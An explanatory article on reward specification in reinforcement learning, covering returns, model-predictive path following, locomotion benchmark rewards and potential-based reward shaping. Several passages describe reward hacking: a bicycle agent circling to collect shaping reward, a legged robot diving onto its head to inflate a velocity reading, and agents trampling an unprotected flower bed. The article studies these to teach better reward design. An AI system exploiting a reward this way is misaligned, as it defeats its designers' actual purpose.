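# Reward specification in reinforcement learning: what a task reward leaves open and how it shapes the solution

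## What a reward function says and what it leaves open

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from rewards, which are numbers that score what happens when it acts. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. Nobody shows the agent the correct action. A designer who wants a robot to walk might write a reward function that rewards forward motion, and a learning algorithm then searches for a way of moving that collects as much reward as possible. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) uses the term reward specification for providing an agent with a reward function. Roy observes that many researchers never face this problem, because most work reports results on established benchmarks that already include rewards. Anyone who applies reinforcement learning to a new task has to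 write the reward function, and much of what the agent learns to do may depend on things the reward function doesn't specify.

### States, actions and return

The standard model divides time into steps. At step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, which for a walking robot is the positions and velocities of its body and joints. It takes an action $a_t$, such as a set of motor commands, receives a reward $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$ and arrives in a new state. The dynamics describe how the next state depends on the current state and action, and the agent usually doesn't know them at the outset. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns each state either an action or a probability for each possible action.

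The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present step onward:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to future rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ about 90 per cent as much. At $\gamma = 0$ the agent maximizes only the immediate reward. For a task that ends, $\gamma$ can equal 1, which makes the return a plain sum of the rewards.

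### Learning by trial and planning with a model

There are two broad ways to turn a reward function into behaviour. In model-free learning, the agent acts, observes the return that follows, and adjusts its policy so that actions with good results become more frequent. It doesn't have to predict what an action will do, but it needs a lot of experience, often millions of steps. In model-based learning, the agent first learns a model of the dynamics, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and uses it to compare courses of action before taking any of them.

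Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, did this for simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots. Their model was a neural network, and they chose actions by model predictive control (MPC), a loop of three steps:

1. Plan. From the current state, the controller draws many random sequences of $H$ actions, predicts with the model where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards and keeps the sequence with the highest total.
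2. Act. The robot executes the first action of that sequence and no more.
3. Replan. The controller observes the state that actually results, throws the rest of the plan away and goes back to the first step.

The number $H$ is the planning horizon. When the four-legged robot in these experiments had to follow a path, the controller compared 7,000 sequences of 15 actions at every step, and since one step lasted 0.02 seconds it looked 0.3 seconds ahead. Constant replanning keeps errors in the model from piling up, because every plan starts from the true state. The horizon also changes what the controller is maximising. It no longer works with the full return but with a truncated sum,

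$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} r(\hat{s}_{t+k}, a_{t+k}),$$

where $\hat{s}$ marks a predicted state. Discounting shrinks distant rewards gradually, whereas the horizon removes everything beyond it at a stroke.

A model-free learner trains its policy on a particular reward, so a new reward means more training. In model predictive control (MPC), the model covers only the dynamics, and the controller uses the reward when it compares candidate action sequences. Nagabandi and colleagues trained one model per robot for path following, then had the robot follow different paths by changing the reward.

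### What is wanted, and how

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook is the standard introduction to the field, advise designers to use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." In the usual example, a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because if it is also rewarded for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture them and lose the game. On this view, knowledge about how to play well belongs outside the reward.

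Designers seldom follow this advice. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92 per cent of whom had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error, adjusting it until the agent did well. It adds in a footnote that Sutton and Barto break their own rule in one of their textbook's algorithms, where the agent receives a bonus for exploring. Designers adjust rewards because tasks are often judged only by success or failure. An agent that receives 1 for success and 0 for everything else may go a very long time without a success to learn from, so designers substitute a function that gives rewards more often.

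It therefore helps to distinguish the task metric, which measures the success the designer cares about, from the reward, which the agent receives. Booth and colleagues write the metric as a function $M$ of a whole trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions, and the reward as a function $r$ of a single step. Their test problem is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, in which an agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. The metric is the number of steps, out of 200, that the agent spends without hunger. A reward of 1 for every such step would match the metric exactly, but many algorithms learn faster from a reward that also encourages quenching thirst or penalizes hunger. The designer then has to judge the result by the metric, since a high total of the substitute reward doesn't show that the agent does well on the metric.

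An outcome reward in the spirit of Sutton and Barto's advice depends on what the agent achieves and does not directly specify how. For example, the path-following reward of Nagabandi and colleagues increases with progress along the path and decreases with distance from it, so each robot has to find its own gait. A task with few enough solutions to count shows most clearly what such a reward leaves open.

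### A flower bed on a three-by-three grid

An agent starts in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the bottom right corner. It moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and receives a reward of −1 for each step. The centre square is a flower bed. The designer would prefer the flowers to survive, but the reward function includes only the step penalty.

The shortest routes take four steps, two to the right and two down, in any order. There are six such routes, and with $\gamma = 1$ they all earn a return of −4, the highest possible. Four of them go through the centre and trample the bed, while the other two run along the edges. The agent's behaviour is underdetermined here, meaning that several different policies earn the same return, or nearly the same, and the reward does not determine which of them the agent will follow. An agent that wanders for ten steps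 does earn less than one that goes straight to the goal, but a four-step route earns the same return whether it tramples the bed or avoids it.

Such a tie is easy to break. Any positive penalty for stepping on the bed will do it, and in exact arithmetic 0.001 works as well as 100. (A learner whose estimates of return are off by more than 0.001 might still fail to notice, which is why near-ties belong in the definition.)

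Now suppose the map changes so that every route around the bed takes two steps more than the route across it. With the same reward function, trampling earns −4 and the careful route earns −6. The reward is now misspecified, meaning that some unwanted behaviour earns more than the intended behaviour. The size of the penalty for trampling now matters, because it must exceed 2 for the careful route to earn more. A penalty of 1 reflects the designer's preference for the careful route but is too small to stop the agent from walking over the flowers.

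| Route around the bed | Reward for stepping on the bed | Return across | Return around | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 0 | −4 | −4 | Underdetermined |
| Same length | −0.5 | −4.5 | −4 | As intended |
| Same length | +1 | −3 | −4 | Misspecified |
| Two steps longer | 0 | −4 | −6 | Misspecified |
| Two steps longer | −1 | −5 | −6 | Misspecified |
| Two steps longer | −3 | −7 | −6 | As intended |

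The bonus in the third row is the most obvious kind of misspecification because it directly rewards the damage. If every visit to the flowers earned more than 2, the agent would also never walk to the goal, because stepping off the flowers and back on takes only two steps and it would gain on each round trip. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is the usual name for behaviour that earns high reward but defeats the designer's purpose. Researchers have also proposed formal definitions of it.

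Both faults can produce the same trampled flowers, so a designer cannot tell from the outcome alone which one is responsible. Further training affects them differently. A better optimiser will not fix an underdetermined reward, but the reward gives it no incentive to behave worse. Under a misspecified reward, a better optimiser finds the unwanted behaviour more reliably. As the change of map shows, an omission that is harmless in one environment can make the bad behaviour earn more reward in another, even though the reward function is the same. This happens whenever protecting the neglected thing takes effort.

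The discount factor also changes the threshold. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two extra steps are discounted more than the penalty, because they come late and the penalty falls on the second step. The penalty then has to exceed only $\gamma^3 + \gamma^4$, or about 1.39, compared with 2 without discounting. A penalty of 1.5 would therefore protect the flowers with $\gamma = 0.9$ but not without discounting.

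### What settles a tie

The reward does not determine which of the six routes the agent takes, so something else must, and that may be the search method. An agent that picks one of the six routes at random, each with equal probability, tramples the bed two times in three. If it instead tosses a coin at each square to choose between the moves that still lead to a shortest route, it tramples the bed half the time. A program that always tries "right" before "down" and keeps the first of several equal options goes along the top edge and down the side, so it always avoids the bed. A designer who tested only this last program might well conclude, wrongly, that the reward protects the bed.

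The dynamics can also determine which route is best. If mud in the two unused corners made some steps out of them fail, the edge routes would take longer on average, and the agent would do better to go through the centre. In a robot, limb weight, motor strength and floor friction have a similar effect. Many gaits might follow a given path, but the body makes some faster or easier to find than others.

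The solution can also depend on the agent's initial experience. Nagabandi and colleagues first trained their models on random actions. For the swimmer, small random variations in the starting position were not enough, and they had to start it facing in every direction before it could follow arbitrary paths. A planner can hardly choose a manoeuvre whose effects its model cannot predict. The influence of the starting data does not always last, though. When they let the robots collect more data with their own controller and retrained the model on it, runs that had begun with little random data still reached a high final score. They compared only scores, and two gaits with the same score may look quite different.

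Finally, chance can affect the solution. The MPC controller above draws random sequences and keeps the best one, so when two sequences would earn the same reward, which one it keeps depends on chance. The number of sequences and the length of the horizon have more regular effects. In the same experiments, too short a horizon hurt performance, and for one robot so did a long one, because predictions far ahead became inaccurate.

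Booth and colleagues offer broader evidence that a reward function does not determine the result by itself. They compared 5,196 reward functions on the food-and-water grid, training the same algorithm with discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5 and with two learning rates, which control how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates. They also tried other algorithms. Some reward functions that led to high scores on the task metric in one setting led to low scores in another, and the rankings of reward functions by score were largely uncorrelated across settings. The scores added up performance over all of training, so they mix how fast the agent learned with how well it performed in the end, and most of these rewards were not exact ties like those in the flower-bed example. Even so, it seems hard to call a reward function good or bad without saying which learner it is for.

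### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that a single number per step is enough to express what people want, because all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) states the hypothesis more precisely: for any preference ordering over possible histories, including gambles between histories, some reward function and discount rule would rank policies in the same order.

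Bowling and colleagues proved that this holds exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the usual axioms of expected utility theory. The preferences must cover every pair of options and must not form cycles. Mixing two options with the same third option must not reverse their order, and for any option ranked between two others, some gamble on those two must be exactly as good. The fifth axiom, which concerns time, requires that placing the same event before two different histories scale the strength of preference between them by a factor that depends only on that event. This factor serves as the discount.

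The hypothesis is that a suitable reward exists, but it gives no method for finding one. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing the reward, but its input must be preferences that already satisfy the axioms. On the second map of the flower-bed example, a reward that does what the designer wants exists, and any penalty above 2 works. To write that reward, the designer has to remember the flowers and then decide how many extra steps they are worth.

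## Stating the outcome: following a path and moving forward

In 2017 the best learned gaits came from model-free methods. Methods that learned a model of the dynamics needed far less data, but most of them relied on simple models that worked poorly for complicated bodies. Nagabandi and colleagues found no demonstration of PILCO, a model-based method known for its efficiency, on a task with more than 11 dimensions. Their own hardest task was the ant, a simulated four-legged robot with 49 dimensions, 41 for its state and 8 for its motor commands. They aimed to show that a neural network could model such a body well enough to control it. Their work is an unusually clean example of an outcome reward because the path reward played no part in training.

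### Training without a task

Nagabandi and colleagues had three simulated robots follow paths. The swimmer is a chain of three links that pushes itself through a fluid, the half-cheetah is a two-legged runner that can move only in a vertical plane, and the ant can walk in any direction. To collect data, they drew every motor command at random between −1 and 1 and recorded the resulting states. They then trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 500 units to predict how the state changes over one step. Predicting the change works better than predicting the next state, because consecutive states are so similar that the effect of an action is hard to detect.

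None of this data was related to paths, and the reward was used only at run time. For path following, the team skipped the later rounds of data collection that they used elsewhere, so each robot relied on a model learned from its own random movements.

| | Swimmer | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of random action | 100,000 | 200,000 | 700,000 |
| Length of one step | 0.15 s | 0.01 s | 0.02 s |
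| Simulated time, approximately | 4 hours | 33 minutes | 4 hours |
| Planning horizon | 5 steps (0.75 s) | 10 steps (0.1 s) | 15 steps (0.3 s) |
| Action sequences per plan | 5,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 |

### The path reward, term by term

The user describes a path with a few waypoints, which are positions $(x, y)$ for the robot's centre of mass. The program joins consecutive waypoints with straight line segments. To score a candidate action sequence, it predicts the robot's position after each action, finds the segment closest to that position and computes two quantities: the perpendicular distance $d_t$ from the segment, and the distance $p_t$ that the robot has covered along it. The score of a sequence of $H$ actions is

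$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \big[ -\alpha\, d_t + \beta\,(p_t - p_{t-1}) \big],$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights. The $\alpha$ term penalises straying from the path, and the $\beta$ term rewards progress along it. Without the progress term, a robot that stood still on the path would get the best possible score.

Suppose the robot starts at $(0, 0)$, the segment runs to $(1, 0)$, and the controller compares two three-step candidates. Distances are in metres.

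| Candidate | Predicted positions | Sum of distances from the path | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and straight | (0.10, 0), (0.20, 0), (0.30, 0) | 0 | 0.30 | $0.30\beta$ |
| Fast and drifting | (0.15, 0.05), (0.30, 0.10), (0.45, 0.15) | 0.30 | 0.45 | $0.45\beta - 0.30\alpha$ |

With both weights at 1, the slow candidate scores 0.30 and the fast one 0.15, so the robot keeps to the line. The fast candidate scores higher once $\beta$ is more than twice $\alpha$. Both are reasonable ways to follow a path, but even a designer with no view on which is better has to choose weights that favour one of them.

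The two terms also add up differently over time. On a single segment, the progress terms cancel to leave $\beta\,(p_H - p_0)$, so only the start and end positions count. The distance penalty applies at every step the robot is off the line. If the simulator took steps half as long, the drifting motion would pass through six positions instead of three, and its distances would sum to 0.525, while its progress would still be 0.45. The fast candidate would then win only if $\beta$ were more than 3.5 times $\alpha$. Weights that suit the swimmer, with its long steps, would therefore hold the ant to its path much more strictly.

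The formula can also penalize a robot for turning a corner. If $p_t$ is the distance from the start of the current segment, progress drops from 1 to 0 when the robot finishes a one-metre segment and starts the next, which subtracts $\beta$ from its reward. Measuring $p_t$ along the whole path removes this penalty but can create a worse problem on a U-turn. A robot that cut across from the outward leg to the return leg would get a large reward, as if it had covered all the ground in between. An implementer can prevent this by letting the robot advance only from each segment to the next. The published pseudocode leaves such details open, though they can determine whether the reward is misspecified.

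### Two gaits with one score

Suppose the ant can produce the slow, straight track either by stepping with diagonal pairs of legs or by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging the back ones. If the predicted positions are the same, both gaits score $0.30\beta$, whatever the weights. Of the 41 numbers in the ant's state, the formula uses only the two for horizontal position. It has no term for the legs, the height of the body or the effort of the motors, so the reward does not determine the gait. Nagabandi and colleagues write that the algorithm "must discover a suitable gait entirely on its own."

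The paper presents the formula as an example and suggests adding penalties for jumping too high or falling down. In the released code, the planning function in *mpc controller* also accepts a heading penalty factor, which the published formula lacks, alongside the weights for distance and progress. A heading penalty would distinguish some behaviors that the published formula scores equally, such as an ant walking forward along the path and one walking sideways.

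### What the robots did

All three robots followed their paths. The videos listed in the code repository *nn dynamics* show the ant walking straight, turning left, turning right and making a U-turn. The swimmer goes straight and turns both ways. The half-cheetah, which cannot turn, runs forward, backward, or forward and then backward. One model per robot was enough for all these paths, although Nagabandi and colleagues point out that a curve or a U-turn is much more complex than anything the robots had done during their random movements.

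In the conference version of the paper, Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2018) report that following arbitrary paths took 3, 10 and 14 per cent of the data that a model-free learner needed just to move forward competently. The 14 per cent figure is for the ant, which needed about 5 million steps with model-free learning. These figures compare how soon each method becomes competent, but model-free learning later reached higher speeds.

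The results give less evidence about the gaits themselves. Nagabandi and colleagues show sample tracks and videos, and they call the gaits stable and plausible, which is a judgement by eye. A track shows how well the robot did what the reward describes, but anyone who wants to know whether the ant stepped or dragged itself has to watch the video.

### Rewards for moving forward

A path reward must be written for each new path, whereas standard benchmarks mostly reward speed in one fixed direction. Nagabandi and colleagues used these benchmark rewards to compare their method with model-free learning, and added a fourth robot, the one-legged hopper. Let $v$ be the robot's forward velocity and $a$ the list of its motor commands, so that $\lVert a \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared commands. The *Swimmer*, *Half Cheetah*, *Hopper* and *Ant* pages of Gymnasium, a software library of standard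 environments, give the current versions, which use different weights.

| Robot | Reward per step in 2017 | Current default | Highest control cost per step now | When an episode ends early now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | $v - 0.5\,\lVert a/50 \rVert^2$ | $v - 0.0001\,\lVert a \rVert^2$ | 0.0002 | Never |
| Half-cheetah | $v - 0.05\,\lVert a \rVert^2$ | $v - 0.1\,\lVert a \rVert^2$ | 0.6 | Never |
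| Hopper | $v + 1 - 0.005\,\lVert a/200 \rVert^2$ | $v + 1 - 0.001\,\lVert a \rVert^2$ | 0.003 | Torso drops to 0.7 m or tilts by 0.2 radians |
| Ant | $v + 0.5 - 0.005\,\lVert a/150 \rVert^2$ | $v + 1 - 0.5\,\lVert a \rVert^2$ − contact cost | 4 | Torso height leaves the range 0.2–1.0 m |

The forward term rewards distance. Gymnasium computes $v$ as the distance moved in a step divided by the step's duration, so the forward rewards in an undiscounted episode add up to the total distance divided by that duration. A robot that lurches and pauses receives as much reward from this term as one that moves smoothly, provided both end up in the same place.

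The control cost separates gaits that are equally fast. If two gaits reach the same speed, the one with the smaller sum of squared commands earns more. Squaring makes strong commands disproportionately expensive: one motor at full strength costs as much as four motors at half strength. The term therefore favours gaits that spread the work over several joints. (Squared commands are only a rough stand-in for the energy a robot uses.)

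How much the control cost affects the solution depends on its size relative to the speed term. In the current versions each command lies between −1 and 1, so the highest possible cost is the weight times the number of motors. For the hopper that is 0.003 per step. If running every motor at full strength makes the hopper more than 0.003 metres per second faster, its total reward still rises, so the cost can do little more than decide between behaviours that would otherwise score almost the same. The ant's cost can reach 4 per step. Leaving contact forces aside, an ant with all eight motors at full strength would have to move faster than 4 metres per second to get more reward than an ant that stayed healthy and did nothing. This cost is large enough that the learner will give up speed to reduce it.

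The ant's control penalty was probably much smaller in 2017. If the divisor of 150 in the older formula scales the commands to the range from −1 to 1, as seems likely, the penalty could not exceed 0.04 per step, a hundredth of the present maximum. The rewards for moving forward used in two papers may therefore favor noticeably different gaits.

### What the survival bonus settles

The hopper and the ant can fall over, and their rewards include a constant bonus for every step they remain healthy. By default, an episode ends after 1,000 steps or as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy. Because the bonus is 1 and the reward adds forward speed in metres per second, staying healthy for a second earns as much as moving forward a metre.

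This comparison of three hoppers ignores discounting and the control cost. The first throws itself forward at 2 metres per second and falls after 50 steps. The second stands still for the whole episode, and the third hops steadily at 1 metre per second.

| Behaviour | Return without the bonus | Return with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Dives for 50 steps | 100 | 150 |
| Stands still for 1,000 steps | 0 | 1,000 |
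| Hops for 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Steady hopping earns the most in both columns, because a robot that has fallen can earn nothing more. Without the bonus, diving earns more than standing still, and the bonus reverses that order. This matters early in training, when the learner has not yet found a steady hop and can only compare failed attempts, because practising dives may not lead to a good gait. The bonus can also discourage exploration, because a hopper that has learned to stand still already collects half the return of a slow, steady hopper and risks losing it by experimenting. Gymnasium lists a reward threshold of 3,800 for the hopper. A robot that stays up for the whole episode reaches this at an average speed of about 2.8 metres per second.

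The definition of "healthy" also restricts how the robots can move. The hopper's torso must stay above 0.7 metres and within about 11 degrees of upright, which rules out crawling and deep forward leans even if they would be faster. The ant's check covers the torso's height but not its orientation, so an ant on its back counts as healthy if its torso stays high enough. The half-cheetah has no such check, so sliding on its back would earn the same reward as running if the speed and commands were the same.

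Even these widely used rewards have contained mistakes. Before their current version, the hopper and ant environments gave the survival bonus on every step, even when the robot was unhealthy. By default, the episode ended as soon as the robot became unhealthy, so the error added at most one bonus per episode. Nagabandi and colleagues note that people had tuned the standard rewards, for example by adding conditions that end the episode after a fall. They also found that the speed rewards suited their short-horizon controller less well than path following did.

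### Choosing what to measure

The parts of a jointed body can move at different velocities, so a reward for forward velocity has to specify which part to measure. Gymnasium uses the torso for the hopper and the ant, and the front tip of the body for the swimmer and the half-cheetah. The choice hardly affects the total reward over a long episode, because the tip can't get further from the rest of the robot than the length of its body. But it can matter a great deal over a few steps, since a swimmer can swing its head forward and register a high speed while its centre of mass stays where it was.

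A real robot showed what can go wrong. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained a four-legged Unitree A1 from scratch, without a simulator, in about 20 minutes. Their reward had two parts. It subtracted 0.1 times the square of the robot's turning rate, and it paid for forward velocity up to a target. With a target speed of $v_t$, the velocity part is 1 anywhere between $v_t$ and $2v_t$, and it falls off linearly to 0 on both sides, reaching 0 at $-v_t$ and at $4v_t$. A robot that stands still receives 0.5. (For speeds above $2v_t$ the formula as printed does not fit this description, since it drops straight to 0.5 and later goes below zero. Anyone who copies it should measure the excess from $2v_t$.)

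In early experiments, Smith and colleagues measured forward velocity in the robot's own frame, along a line from its tail to its head. The robot learned to dive forward onto its head. When the body tips nose down by an angle $\theta$ while falling at speed $w$, the fall adds $w \sin\theta$ to the velocity along that line. At 30 degrees, half the falling speed counts as forward motion, and at 90 degrees all of it does. They wanted motion parallel to the ground, so they projected the forward velocity onto the ground plane. After that change, a robot falling with its nose straight down has no forward velocity.

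The body-frame measurement did more than score good and bad behaviour equally, because it gave a fall some of the reward meant for walking. Still, it isn't certain that the reward was misspecified in the strict sense, because that depends on what happened after the fall. In the final set-up, an episode ends when the robot tips by more than 30 degrees, so a robot that walks steadily collects more reward over time than one that dives. But a robot in its first minutes of training cannot walk. If the early reward had the same shape as the published one, a dive could briefly earn up to twice as much per step as standing still. A learner can settle on bad behaviour that earns more than anything else it has tried, even when good behaviour would earn more.

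Another measurement error in the same project did little harm. Outdoors, Smith and colleagues had to estimate velocity from the robot's onboard sensors, and the estimates were less accurate than an indoor tracking system's and consistently too low. The robot still learned effective gaits. An estimate that is too low for every gait lowers all the scores but mostly preserves their order, although the robot has to move somewhat faster than intended to earn the full reward. Measuring in the wrong frame changed the order because it raised the score of a fall. A designer who checks a sensor only for average accuracy could easily worry about the wrong error.

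### The case for leaving the means open

Smith and colleagues contrast their short reward with those in earlier work on legged robots, some of which had tens of terms. The short reward was enough to produce natural-looking gaits, partly because they limited how far each joint could move from a default pose. In simulation, the robot made no progress without this limit. Within the limit, the robot adapted its gait to the ground. On a thick layer of bark mulch, where it sank halfway up its legs, it learned to kick its front feet up and dig through. On a foam mattress, it had to learn not to drag the fabric cover along with its feet. A reward written for a particular foot height or rhythm on a laboratory floor might have made both adaptations harder to learn.

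Designers may also leave the means open because they don't know the best ones. The most famous example is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour by AI systems, includes accounts of the move from two people who had worked on the program. One of them, David Silver, was at the match in Seoul and recalls that Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move was a shoulder hit, which players learn to make on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. AlphaGo won the game, and Silver says the idea is now part of Go knowledge.

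A reward for following expert practice would have counted against AlphaGo's Move 37. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, so it could keep an unconventional move if it led to more wins. Silver describes something similar in its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself. Over 40 days of training, it rediscovered the corner sequences that human players had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study.

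Go, however, is an especially favourable case. Winning is the task metric itself, and the rules exclude every move that players would regard as cheating, so there is no reason to object to a strange move that wins. The A1's reward used a speed reading as a substitute for what the designers wanted, and falling turned out to produce a high reading. Dharna and colleagues likewise say that the optimisation that finds new strategies also finds ways to exploit a reward that only approximates what people want. Their examples can't show how often each happens, since they chose them for being surprising.

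When a reward leaves the means open, the designer finds out what they are only afterwards. In DeepMind's London office, a colleague with a deep knowledge of Go was explaining the match to the others when AlphaGo played Move 37. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room, remembers him pausing, taken aback. The group spent the next hour or two trying to work out what the program's plan might be. They had helped to build AlphaGo, but they could infer from its reward only that the move was probably meant to win.

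That delay is harmless in a board game, but some consequences of an outcome reward, such as the risk a strategy carries, take longer to notice than an odd move. Dharna and colleagues describe Diplodocus, a Meta AI program that plays a version of the strategy game Diplomacy in which the players cannot talk. When it played Germany, usually a land power, it built a fleet and left its western border weak. The plan depended on France not attacking, and most French players didn't. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who competed against the program, thinks experienced players could improve their average results by copying it. He has adopted some of its ideas but still doesn't play the full opening, because he doesn't want to risk a bad result in a game he might otherwise have done well in. A program that maximises expected return gives no extra weight to consistency, so a designer who wants consistency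 has to include it in the reward.

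## Adding guidance without changing the task

An outcome reward can teach an agent only if the agent sometimes achieves at least part of the outcome. A robot rewarded for its forward speed gets a slightly different reward for almost every movement, so it can improve from the start. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, so every game had a winner that earned the reward. Many tasks have neither a reward that varies with almost every action nor a guaranteed winner.

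Suppose success takes ten correct actions in a row, with four to choose from each time, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. An agent that acts at random will succeed about once in a million attempts. Until it first succeeds, every attempt returns 0, so the learner can't tell an attempt with nine correct actions from one with none. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, notes that if a learner's initial estimates of future reward are too low, the time it needs to reach a goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

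Designers respond with reward shaping, which adds reward for intermediate progress. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed teaching animals complex behaviour by guiding them through simple actions. An animal trainer can stop giving food for a simple action once the animal has learned it, but a reward function usually stays the same throughout training, so an agent can keep collecting reward for the simple action indefinitely.

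### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, quotes their account of what happened: the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. (Some later accounts have it circling the goal instead.)

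Circling earned reward because part of each lap moved the agent towards the goal. The nearest and farthest points on a circle around the start differ in distance from the goal by the circle's diameter, so each lap included 40 to 100 metres of approach. If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, ten laps of the largest circle earned as much as riding all the way to the goal, and the agent could earn more by continuing to circle.

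Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with the goal beyond the last one. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the final step into the goal, which gives 100, and there is no discounting. An agent that starts at the left end and goes straight to the goal earns −3 + 100 = 97. If a designer adds 3 for each of the three steps to the right before the final one, the direct route earns 106. But stepping right and then back left now earns 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can always increase its return by repeating this loop once more before going to the goal. After 107 loops, it has already earned more than the direct route would give.

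With discounting, the same bonus may do no harm. At $\gamma = 0.99$, riding back and forth forever is worth about 51 and the direct ride about 103, so the agent still heads for the goal. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the values are about 501 and 106, so the agent does better by riding back and forth. The reward becomes misspecified somewhere around $\gamma = 0.995$, so a designer who raised the discount factor to make the agent more far-sighted could cause this problem without changing the reward function.

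### Rewarding a change in potential

Randløv and Alstrøm's bonus covered the approach but not the retreat, so the obvious repair is to take back on the way out whatever the agent earned on the way in. Ng, Harada and Russell turned this into a general method in 1999. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the usual reward plus

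$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Wiewiora compares the potential to a landscape where the agent earns extra reward for climbing and loses it again for descending. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, under the conditions set out below, a policy is optimal with the added reward if and only if it is optimal without it.

The proof needs little more than addition. Over an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

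$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big].$$

The potential of every state between the start and the end appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel, leaving

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the episode ends in a state with zero potential, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The same is true if the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero. The agent can't affect $-\Phi(s_0)$ because it doesn't choose where it starts, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. As Klassen points out, this preserves the differences in return between policies, so a policy whose return is 5 below the best one's is still 5 below it after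 shaping.

For the row of four positions, let the potentials be −9, −6, −3 and 0 from left to right, and 0 at the goal. (Klassen uses 0 to 9, but only the differences matter here.) A step to the right still adds 3, and a step to the left now subtracts 3.

| Behaviour | Original return | With 3 for each step right | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
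| One lap, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten laps, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |
| 200 laps, goal not reached | −400 | 200 | −400 |

With potential-based shaping, the total reward for a lap is still −2, as in the original task. Shaping adds exactly 9 to the total reward of each ride that reaches the goal, which is the negative of the starting position's potential.

According to *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975, called the transformation method. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse. If the designer can assume almost nothing about the task, potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular task, as the bonus of 3 is at $\gamma = 0.99$, but the designer has to know the task well enough to check.

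### Endings, discounting and what counts as a state

The derivation holds only if the last term disappears, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a delivery robot receives an undiscounted reward of 1 for a delivery, and an episode ends with either a delivery or a flat battery. The potential is 0 at the depot, 5 at the customer's door and 0 after a delivery. A robot that delivers its parcel gains 5 on the way and loses 5 on the last step, for a total return of 1. If the designer leaves the potential at 5 when the battery dies outside the door, a robot that stops there gets a total return of 5, so the shaping rewards this failure more than a delivery.

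Setting the potential to zero at every ending, good or bad, solves the problem. The stranded robot then loses its 5 as well and finishes with 0. If a time limit is part of the task, the last step has to subtract the potential of whatever state the agent is in. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the learner can treat the episode as if it continued and needs no correction.

The progress term in the path reward of Nagabandi and colleagues cancels in the same way, but the final position has to stay in the sum because it is the outcome the designer wants. Applying the rule about endings to that term would remove all the reward for the robot's progress.

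The discount factor in $F$ also has to match the learner's. A designer who writes $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for a learner that discounts leaves a remainder of

$$(1-\gamma)\big[\Phi(s_1) + \gamma\Phi(s_2) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_3) + \dots\big],$$

which works like a reward for being in states with high potential. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent in a state with a potential of 100 would earn 1 extra for every step it remained there. For tasks with no discounting at all, Klassen's slides add the condition that the agent must eventually reach an ending whatever policy it follows. Otherwise the sums may never settle.

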